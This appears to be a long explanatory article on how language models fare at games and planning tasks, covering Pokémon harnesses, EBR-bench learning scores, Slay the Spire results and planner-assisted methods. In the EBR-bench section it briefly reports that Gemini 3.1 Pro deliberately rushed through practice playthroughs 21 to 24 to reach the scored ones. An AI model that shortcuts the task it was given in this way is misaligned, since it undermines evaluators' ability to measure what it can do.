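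Each model plays every game twice, once with the official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps. Its progress is the share of labelled checkpoints it passes. Late in a game, the history can exceed 100,000 tokens.

The models tested in August 2025 still lost track of what had happened. Some acted as if they had picked up objects they had never taken. In *Zork I*, models were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had followed up.

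If the way up was north, up, east, then the way down is west, down, south. To work this out, the model has to find the right three entries among hundreds, replace each direction with its opposite, and reverse their order. It could fail at any of these steps, but only the first would be a failure of memory in the ordinary sense. A player with a mental map would not need to look up the route. Phan and colleagues take the models' failure to get back down the cliff as evidence that they have trouble building and using such maps.

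Longer histories also made models more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new plans. Gemini 2.5 had shown a similar pattern when it played Pokémon. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task, where models whose history contained mistakes made more of them. A short, accurate set of notes may therefore serve a model better than a complete record, which would help explain why tidying Qwen's map file worked so well.

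### Pokémon with different aids

The Pokémon runs of 2025 made the harness's influence widely known, because thousands of people could watch the models play and get stuck. Pokémon doesn't require quick reactions, but the player has to cross a large world, navigate caves and remember what characters have said.

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude received screenshots, kept its own notes, and could press buttons or ask to walk to a point on the screen. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the game's eight gym badges, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet, from the year before, never left the house where the story begins. In May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer.

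| Aid | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshots, with some data from the game's memory | Screenshots, with more of the game's memory as text |
| Map | None beyond the current screen | A text map of the areas explored so far |
| Notes | Files that Claude edited itself | Regular summaries and a list of goals |
| Help with routes | Walking to a point on the screen | A separate copy of Gemini for finding paths, and another for boulder puzzles |

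The runs don't establish that Gemini was the better player, and Zhang himself warned against comparing them. A map of explored areas reduces how much of a cave the model has to remember, and a path-finding helper does part of the planning. Zhang also changed the harness during Gemini's first run. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, that run took 813 hours, and a second run with the finished harness took about half as long. Both runs used the same model family, so better aids probably account for much of the difference.

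Later models have progressed well beyond these runs. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the original game. The harness still matters for newer models. ARC Prize reported two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

### Switching the aids on and off

The Pokémon runs differed in too many ways to show how much any single aid helped. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) designed *lmgame-Bench* to allow a fairer comparison. They had each model play games such as Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and *Super Mario Bros.* with and without a set of aids. One aid turned the screen into text, such as a table of where every box and wall is. Another kept a record of recent moves and had the model reflect on them. Many runs were no better than random play without the aids, but most beat it with them, and the differences between models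 became easier to see.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, gives models almost no help. Models receive only the screen and a description of the controls and the goal, and they must finish whole games from the 1990s. The researchers kept three of the ten games secret to discourage developers from tuning systems to specific games. A program tracked progress by comparing the screen with scenes from recorded walkthroughs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. In an easier version that paused the game while the model was thinking, the best score was 1.6%.

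Real-time play was clearly one obstacle, because a model that takes several seconds to reply will be hit before it can dodge. But even when the games paused while the model replied, more than 98% of them were left unfinished, so slow replies were far from the only problem.

By autumn 2026, models could sustain much longer runs if the game paused while they thought. Notebookcheck reports that an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play the 3D puzzle game *Portal* without a walkthrough. The game paused whenever the model needed to think, then ran in real time while the model made its next series of moves. In 2025, the best models had hardly got beyond the opening scenes of comparable games, although *Portal* was not part of VideoGameBench and one enthusiast's run is not a controlled test.

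How much help a model should get depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of planning should give the model a clear view of the game, since a model that mistakes a wall for a door will fail however well it plans. If the aim is to find out whether the model could replace a person at the computer, it should get only what the person has. In either case, a path-finding tool is harder to justify if the game consists largely of finding paths.

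### Forty-seven failures with labels

In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) read the records of 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro and sorted them by cause. The four tasks are new, but each is long, with a limit of 120 or 200 steps, and hides its rules. In the simplest, the player has to turn on a set of lights, and each switch works only under a hidden condition. For example, the switch for light 3 might work only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off.

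The researchers could attach several labels to the same record.

| Label | Meaning | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives properly | 38 |
| Memory | Found useful information but later failed to retrieve or use it | 27 |
| Stagnation | Kept repeating invalid actions despite being told they had failed | 13 |
| Planning | Could not form a high-level plan | 2 |

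They conclude that planning is not the main bottleneck, but the label counts alone can't establish this. The 47 records have 80 labels between them, and at least 18 records must have both of the two most common labels, so the table doesn't show which problem came first or which one decided the outcome.

An example from the researchers shows how hard it is to choose a label for a failure. A model turns on light 2, then light 3, and concludes that light 3 depends only on light 2, overlooking that light 1 was off. This could be poor exploration, because the model never tried light 3 with light 1 on. It could be poor memory, if an earlier failure had shown that light 1 mattered. It could also be a faulty inference, for which the table has no label.

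"Planning" also has a narrow meaning here. To find out which of two rules is true, a player may have to flip several switches in the right order to create a situation where the rules predict different results. This is a sequence of actions leading to a goal, in this case information, but under these labels a failure to do it counts as a failure of exploration. Planning failures look so rare partly because the definition excludes cases like this.

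A more convincing test comes from the same study. Xu and colleagues told the models the hidden rules and had them try again.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| Repair a software project with conflicting packages | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| Trade stocks (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 135.5% |
| Run a power grid with changing wind and sun | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

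Gemini solved every lights task once it knew the rules, so it could plan well enough but had failed to discover them. GPT-5 also improved from 28.3% to 100%. This supports the view that models often fail to learn how an environment works, rather than failing to plan in it.

Knowing the rules did not help Gemini in the power grid game, where its score fell. With only 30 tasks the drop may be chance, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen elsewhere. The player has to meet demand every day for 120 days, stay within a budget, limit carbon emissions and avoid sudden changes, and three bad days in a row end the game. Scheduling is still difficult when the player knows how the wind varies, and most people in the study failed too. Planning, or accurate arithmetic over many days, may well limit performance in this game.

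The memory label has a different weakness, since the harness may have caused some of the 27 memory failures. To save space, it kept the record of actions and results but removed the model's reasoning from earlier steps, much as the Standard harness does on ARC-AGI-3. Rerunning the tasks with that reasoning preserved would show how many failures the harness caused.

The cause of repeated invalid actions is also unclear. Xu and colleagues found that models which looped more also succeeded less, but a model may loop because it is already failing and can't generate another action to try. If a list of untried actions ended the loop, that would suggest the model had trouble generating alternatives, whereas a loop that ended after a reminder of earlier error messages would suggest a memory problem.

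A model's behavior in longer games is even more open to interpretation. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI system. After an exploding monster destroyed its progress, the model grew potatoes for hours. It may have been stuck, it may have forgotten its original goal, or it may have been cautiously building up food before another attempt. Restarting the game from that point several times, including once with a reminder of the goal and once with a full store of food, would help distinguish these explanations.

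## Do models improve at a game by playing it again?

Most game benchmarks score separate attempts, so a model starts each one with no record of the last. People usually get better at a game by playing it several times, and employers expect new staff to improve with practice too. A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so it can carry a lesson from one game to the next only as text, in the conversation history, in the summary that replaces that history at compaction, or in notes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench to test how well models do this.

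### Ten playthroughs with notes

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a board game played almost entirely with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch chose the game because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25 days. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play those five days.

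A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which are missions, rewards and certain notable events. The model can look up the rules, the cards and the map, but it has to discover what counts as an objective.

Each run normally consists of ten playthroughs. The prompt tells the model that only the last two count and that it can use the first eight to explore and learn. Its score is the better of the last two. The software usually compacts the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough, so the model has to write down any specific detail it will need later.

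In July and August 2026, Epoch had people play under similar conditions, through a text interface. It recruited 15 participants from its staff's networks, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and allowed up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

### Flat scores in July 2026

Epoch AI's first results, published on 1 July, included only one human for comparison, an experienced player who had scored 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far lower and showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but only because the newer models started from a higher level.

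Epoch guessed that new players would achieve between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models did better than many of them. The estimates for the models were noisy because Epoch ran each one only one to three times.

In the 30-playthrough test, only the last six playthroughs counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately skipped some of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, to reach the scored ones sooner.

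### How fatigue shortens the game

The models' main tactical weakness was handling *fatigue*, the game's version of damage. Fatigue moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. Expert players use few resources to deal with a threatening creature before they pursue an objective, but the models often pursued the objective first and took the fatigue.

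| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A deck has 24 cards, and these figures fit the formula

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*),

where *f* is the fatigue per round and the 1 stands for one further card that leaves the deck each round. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds and the two models about 39. Reducing fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 would give the models about 18 more rounds.

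This is partly a planning weakness. Clearing away a creature uses up cards now and achieves no objective, but it leaves more rounds for everything that follows. The weakness could also come from misreading the state of the game or failing to notice which cards would help, and a fatigue count does not distinguish these causes.

### Too few decks

Before each playthrough, the player also has to build the deck. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, which makes this the most important choice in the game. A player combines one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, giving

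4 × 4 × 2 = 32

broad types of deck. With most of the playthroughs free for learning, a sensible player would try a variety. Instead, each model's favourite type accounted for between 50% and 100% of its learning playthroughs. Newer models were no better in this respect, and may have been worse. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

Suppose four of the 32 deck types are very good and a player can't tell in advance which ones. A player who picks one type at random and keeps it has a 12.5% chance of getting a very good one. A player who tries eight different types has about a 70% chance of trying at least one. One playthrough with a good deck can still go badly, so a few repeats would be reasonable to help the player recognise it. Bandit studies of exploration involve the same tension between trying new options and checking old ones.

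Epoch then tested whether models could play well when given advice instead of having to learn from their own games. It gave them a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of, but this added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. If the models' only problem had been failing to discover a good strategy, the guide should have helped much more. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow had a larger effect, so the models may have had trouble turning general advice into particular moves.

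### Measuring what practice adds

A comparison of early and late scores can mislead, because a model that explores properly may score badly at first on purpose. In late July, Epoch therefore introduced a *learning score* that uses two separate sets of runs:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a ten-playthrough run − best of two in a run with only two playthroughs.

In the short run, the prompt tells the model to score as highly as possible straight away. If a model averages 9 objectives after practice and 7 without it, its learning score is 2.

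Epoch measured how much people learned by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two, because it couldn't make them forget the game and start again. This may exaggerate their learning, since they knew the early playthroughs didn't count and may not have tried as hard in them. However, Epoch read the game records and found that people had tried seriously from the start.

The learning score has some weaknesses of its own. It can't exceed the room left below 21, so a model that plays perfectly at once gets a learning score of zero. Taking the better of two playthroughs also rewards inconsistency. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected better of two is about

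μ + 0.56σ.

A model whose spread grew from 2 objectives to 4 with practice would gain 1.1 points without playing any better on average.

Learning scores are also noisy because Epoch now repeats most experiments only five times. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the standard error of a learning score based on five runs of each kind is √(9/5 + 9/5), or about 1.9. Luck could then easily produce a gain of two objectives, but would be unlikely to produce a gain of five.

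The choice of when to compact the history can matter as much as practice does. In August, Epoch compared its limit of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's maximum:

| Model | Effect of compacting earlier, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

For GPT-5.5, the difference is 2.8 objectives. It did better with less of the history, perhaps for the same reason that long histories led models to repeat themselves in text adventures. Fable 5 evidently benefited from the longer history, and Epoch still lets the Fable models keep more of it than the others.

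### What the notes contained

Epoch also paid Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to examine EBR-bench. The auditors praised the game and found one bug, which Epoch fixed. They were more critical of the benchmark as a test of learning, concluding that it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". They thought a better setup would reveal more of the models' ability to learn.

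The auditors found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes from particular games instead of lessons that would apply to the next one. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it thinks the benchmark should partly measure whether models keep good notes without being told to. It also declined to warn models before compaction or to make every provider's model use the same compaction method.

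These decisions bring the benchmark closer to ordinary use, but make a low learning score harder to interpret. The model may have failed to identify a lesson, identified it but not written it down, or written it down where it could not find it again. The AutoMem results for Qwen2.5-32B suggest that poorly organised notes can be a serious obstacle. Forcing models to reorganise their notes would be worth testing as a separate condition, even if Epoch kept it out of the main score.

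More practice, which the auditors suggested, made little difference. Epoch tried 18 playthroughs per run but stopped because the extra ones added little for their cost. Repeating a game does not help much if the player keeps using the same deck and never questions a mistaken belief.

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, a personal blog post about a card game released in March 2026, gives a small example. Claude Opus kept notes as it played, but when one of the game's mechanics confused it, it neither recorded its confusion nor tried to resolve it. A player that writes down only its conclusions has no reminder of what it still needs to find out.

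### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

In September, GPT-6 Astra found a much better strategy, which relied on a single card. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to a summary in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's work. The card let the player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that had held other models back. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had used it to full effect.

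Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed it from all the reference material. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from the new version, and Epoch also reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. In its tests, the ban made no significant difference to several strong models other than Astra, so it left the remaining older scores in place.

Epoch's reason was that the benchmark should measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". This is reasonable, because once a player can avoid fatigue altogether, its score no longer shows whether it has learned to manage fatigue. And if many runs end at 21 out of 21, the benchmark can't distinguish between the best models or detect further improvement.

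But finding the card's potential was arguably the kind of achievement EBR-bench was designed to detect. Astra had broken no rule, and Epoch's best human player had used the same strategy. The other models had the same card and rulebook. Banning the card denies Astra credit for finding the best strategy, and Epoch may have to ban another card when the next model finds another shortcut.

The ban also weakens the comparison with people, who played in July and August, when the card was still legal. The top human score of 21 therefore comes from an easier version of the game than new models play. Epoch could fix this only by having people play again without the card.

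Banning the card makes EBR-bench a better test of tactics but a worse test of whether a model can discover a strategy. Epoch plans to run new models both with and without the card, but its leaderboard shows only the results without it. Publishing both would serve both purposes. Comparing learning scores in the two versions would be especially useful. If Astra finds the strategy in a two-playthrough run, it probably worked the strategy out from the rules, but if it needs eight practice games first, it learned from experience.

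### The latest learning scores

At the time of the July audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, but by October they had risen. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch reports that stronger models also wrote better notes.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The article is undated, but it was probably published after 3 December 2026, because a list in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that runs to that date doesn't include it. It is unclear how the claim that these models were first fits with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives. Opus 5.5 may have made that gain only in a special setting and not in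 the standard test.

The title's comparison with people also depends on how Epoch measured learning. If people's measured learning is too high because they did not fully try to score at first, the models may be even closer to people than the title suggests. A player who starts with a high score also has less room to improve, so equal learning scores would not mean that a model and a person had learned equally well.

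Even so, the July conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models. In five months, they went from no detectable benefit from practice to a substantial one, without any change to their weights during play. This is evidence against treating the earlier flat scores as a fixed limit on language models. It is weaker evidence against the view that models need training on similar situations, because the newer models may have had such training. Epoch suggested in July that focused training could raise scores on EBR-bench and similar games, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it these models received.

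Practice also seems to help when a model stores its lessons in a program instead of notes. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft*. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against the seven strongest opponents. Practice may have raised scores, but a model that writes a working program quickly also has more time left to practise.

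### Slay the Spire

Models can improve at a game through repeated play, but developers can also release better models. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) measures this second kind of progress with SpireClimb, a benchmark published in October. In *Slay the Spire*, the player chooses a path up a tower, wins cards in turn-based fights and adds them to a deck. Death ends the run, and the next one starts from the bottom. A card that helps in the next fight may weaken the deck later, so the game rewards looking ahead. Models also have to play by clicking on the screen.

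The best models' win rate of over 90% at the easiest setting is recent, since six months earlier they had struggled to win at all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give more detailed results:

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest | 98% | – | – |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
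| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% | – | 95% |

The other models that Ou and Chen tested won almost none of their runs at the hardest setting of the original game.

The original game is nearly ten years old, and there is a lot of advice about it on the web. Ou and Chen used the sequel to check whether familiarity with the game explained the scores. Astra won more often in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier for people. Astra won about a fifth as often as the top human players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. Familiarity with the original therefore can't explain all of Astra's success, though it may still have helped, because the sequel uses the same basic rules.

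### Millions of games instead of ten

A program can also improve by training extensively on one game. Amber Eye, a specialised program for *Slay the Spire*, reportedly trained by playing 13.8 million games with the help of search, and then won 90 of 100 games at the top difficulty. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play to finish as many games as Amber Eye did in training.

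The two win rates are comparable only if the character, the game version and the definition of a win were the same, which is unconfirmed. They therefore don't show that Amber Eye is four or five times as good as GPT-6.1 Sol. *Slay the Spire* has four playable characters with different cards, and players win more easily with some than with others. Updates have also changed individual cards. A run can end with the boss of the third act or continue to a much harder final boss, which the player can reach only by collecting three keys.

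The two kinds of system learn differently, whatever their exact win rates. Training changed Amber Eye itself over a huge number of attempts, much as it changed AlphaZero in chess. In EBR-bench, a model has only eight practice games and its own notes to learn from. Under Chollet's measure, the language model would score higher for needing so few games, but the enormous amount of text and other material it had already trained on would count against it.

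### Do game scores predict performance at work?

Epoch AI built EBR-bench partly because it thinks learning a game is a reasonable proxy for learning a job. Mantell and Stewart suggest something similar about SpireClimb, which requires a model to use a computer for long stretches without help. Epoch has also tested models on its own work, which gives some idea of how well game scores predict performance on real work.

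In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but none of the six could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

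In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Again, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best.

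This shows that a model can have an excellent benchmark record and still fall short as an employee, but not that benchmark scores are useless for predicting performance at work. If every model fails to reach a standard, we can't tell from that alone whether the better game players came closer to it. Epoch's tasks are also few and come from a single research organisation with demanding standards.

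The October ranking gives a slight reason for doubt. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were about equal at Epoch's work, but Astra was well ahead in McPheeters's *StarCraft* test, and the updated index gives it a 99% probability of being the more capable model. This could be chance, since only two models are compared, and the *StarCraft* test measures programming under a time limit more than play.

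A proper test would need many models with both kinds of score. It would also have to allow for general ability, since a stronger model will tend to do better at games and at work even if the two have nothing special in common. One could estimate

work score = *a* + *b* · (general ability) + *c* · (game score),

and check whether *c* is clearly above zero. If it is, the game reveals something about work that the general measure misses. The Epoch Capabilities Index would need adjusting before it could serve as that general measure, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench and BALROG among the 59 tests that go into it.

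We may learn more from the kinds of mistakes models make than from their total scores. On Epoch's tasks, models had trouble designing informative experiments. In the July games, they kept playing the same deck when they would have learned more from a different one. If models that try more decks also design better experiments, that would be much stronger evidence of a connection between the two tasks than high scores on both.

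## What external search and program-writing add

Some of the strongest results in planning and games come from systems in which a language model does only part of the work. Other software checks the model's plans, searches on its behalf, or runs code that the model wrote. Researchers disagree about whether success of this kind counts as planning by the model. Most of these systems use one of four arrangements:

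| Arrangement | What the model does | What searches | What people supply | Are the resulting plans valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and check | Writes whole plans | The model, by trying again | A correct checker | Always |
| Tree of proposals | Suggests and rates next steps | A simple search program | A way to divide the task into steps | Only with a separate checker |
| Translation to PDDL | Describes the task formally | A classical planner | Usually the action rules and an example | If the description is right |
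| Written simulator | Writes the game's rules as a program | A game-playing search algorithm | Usually the rules and some recorded play | If the program is right |

### Proposing a plan and checking it

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop in which the model writes a complete plan, external *critics* check it, and a controller turns the problems they find into the next prompt. Critics that check correctness must be reliable programs, such as the validator VAL, but language models can judge style or a user's preferences.

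Take Sussman's puzzle, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C. Suppose that the model tries to put A on B first:

| Step | Proposed action | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Allowed |
| 2 | Put down C | Allowed |
| 3 | Pick up A | Allowed |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Allowed |
| 5 | Pick up B | Not allowed, because A is on B |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached |

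The checker can report that the plan failed without giving details, name the fault at step 5, or suggest a repair. The model made the real mistake at step 3, when it moved A too early. If the model repairs only step 5, it ends up with the wasteful ten-action plan, which the checker accepts.

No invalid plan can pass a checker that has the right rules, but a valid plan may never arrive, because the model has to come up with one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, compared with about a third in one attempt. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%. If each attempt at a Mystery problem had an independent 4.3% chance of success, which was GPT-4's rate in a single attempt with a solved example, 15 attempts would have solved

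1 − 0.957¹⁵ ≈ 48%

of them. Most of these problems evidently stayed out of GPT-4's reach however often it tried.

Classical planners are far more efficient on tasks they can handle, so Kambhampati and colleagues see more use for the loop in problems that are hard to express in PDDL, such as planning a trip to suit someone's budget and tastes. On a travel benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo's best success rate had been 0.7%, adding critics raised success rates about sixfold.

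### Feedback after every action

A model might do better if it received feedback after each action. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PyPDDLEngine, a program that lets a model list the allowed actions, carry one out, see the new state, and start over.

In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks from planning competitions. In the direct version, Claude wrote whole plans and a validator checked them. If a plan was invalid, Claude started again without being told what had gone wrong.

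| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude, one action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |

With step-by-step feedback, the model solved three more tasks than the direct version, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so the gain may be due to chance. The step-by-step version gave up on six tasks because it judged them impossible, but the direct version solved four of them.

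Göbel and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which confirms that an action was legal but doesn't show whether it brought the goal closer. In the three-block puzzle, stacking B on C too early would produce no error message. Coding agents, by contrast, get failing tests that point to a fault. The researchers propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which would test their explanation directly.

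The time limit may also have mattered. One successful step-by-step run took 186 actions and about two minutes, so a task of that length left little time to restart after a mistake. The study provides little evidence about stronger models, which might judge their own progress better.

### Searching among the model's suggestions

In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a program runs the search, while the model suggests next steps and judges how promising each partial solution is. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a step, how the model should rate partial solutions, and which search method to use.

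Their clearest example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is:

- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

At each step, the program asked GPT-4 for possible operations, had it rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five. This is a beam search, but the ratings estimate whether a position can still lead to 24, so the program can keep a step that brings no immediate gain.

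On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with tree search. Counting a game as solved if any of 100 chain-of-thought attempts was correct raised the success rate only to 49%, so search helped more than repeated attempts did. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first operation, and without search the model could not go back and try a different one.

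Kambhampati and colleagues object that the tree is mainly a way to generate varied prompts, which people must design for each problem, and that any guarantee comes from an external check of the answer. That check is easy in arithmetic, but in other tasks someone may have to write a whole simulator.

### Translating the task for a planner

A classical planner can also do the whole search. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' *LLM+P* (2023), a person supplies the PDDL domain file and one example of a task description with its PDDL translation. GPT-4 then translates the new task into PDDL, Fast Downward finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

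The team tried 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the share for which each method produced a valid plan.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | Tree of Thoughts | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| Barman: mix cocktails | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers: carry objects between rooms | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Storage: move crates with hoists | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| Tyreworld: change flat tyres | 15% | 0% | 90% |
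| Termes: build with blocks and climb on them | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile: paint floor tiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tree of Thoughts did poorly partly because it needed so many calls to GPT-4 that most runs reached the 200-second limit. GPT-4 also often failed to detect when a plan had reached the goal, though it ranked partial plans sensibly.

The planner's success depended on GPT-4's translation of the task. Without the example, GPT-4 produced no usable task files. In one file, it invented a fact called "empty" and left out that a block was on the table. In Floortile, it did not state which tiles were connected, so the planner could not move the robots between them.

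Translation has since become much more reliable. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste (2026) had two open models enter objects, facts and goals through software that rejects anything inconsistent with the domain. Across 2,550 tasks in three domains, 98–100% of the translations were exactly right. However, the task descriptions came from templates, and ordinary requests are usually less clearly structured.

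Writing the rules themselves is harder. In Musumeci, Drid and colleagues' *LAPI(S)2* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the domain (the rules) and the task, using feedback from a planner, a validator and a simulator of the real task. Every plan was valid under Claude's rules, but only 73% worked in the simulator, and only 35% did in the Storage domain. A planner guarantees a correct plan only for the task it receives, so it also could not correct GPT-5-mini's mistake when that model described Sokoban corridors of the wrong length.

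### Writing a guide for the search

A model can help a planner without describing the task or choosing any actions, by writing a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A simple one for Blocksworld could be

h(*s*) = 2 × the number of blocks that still have to move.

At the start of Sussman's puzzle, all three blocks have to move, so h is 6. Putting C on the table lowers h to 4. Stacking B on C while C is still on A leaves h at 6, because all three blocks must still move. A search that prefers low values will therefore avoid the tempting mistake of stacking B first.

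In separate work from 2025, Corrêa and colleagues had language models write several such functions in Python for each domain, tested them on training tasks, and kept the best one. The model is needed only once per domain, since the planner can then use the function on any number of tasks. On domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, the chosen functions solved more tasks than hFF, one of the best general-purpose heuristics, even though they ran in Pyperplan, a slow planner written in Python, and hFF ran in Fast Downward, a much faster one written in C++.

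*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the idea to tasks written as ordinary code, including some that are hard to express in PDDL. In many cases, its results matched those of leading planners for numeric tasks.

A bad heuristic can make the search slow or the plan long, but it can't make the planner accept an invalid plan, because the planner still applies the exact rules. This is a stronger guarantee than translation offers, because a model's mistake in translation changes the task itself.

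### Writing a simulator of the game

In games with an opponent, a fixed plan is not enough, so the system has to search again at every move. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's written rules and five recorded playthroughs, and asked for a Python program that simulates the game. The program lists the legal moves, computes the next state, and reports when the game is over and who has won.

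The team's software turned every recorded move into a test. When the program failed a test, Gemini received the error and revised the code, making up to 500 calls. A tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each one. For card games, Gemini also wrote a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen.

The researchers tested ten games, four of which they had invented. Their system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of them. The exception was Hand of War, one of the invented card games. In the five games without hidden information, the system beat Gemini in every overall comparison and played about as well as the same search using the true rules.

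In gin rummy, where scoring has many stages, the program still failed around a fifth of its tests after 500 calls. The system nevertheless outscored Gemini, largely because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

A simulator can pass every test and still be unreliable for planning. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without this rule passed its tests and was right about more than 98% of the states the search visited. The player using it won only 40.4% of its games, while an evenly matched player would have won 49.5%.

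If a random game reveals a rule with probability *r*, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is

(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

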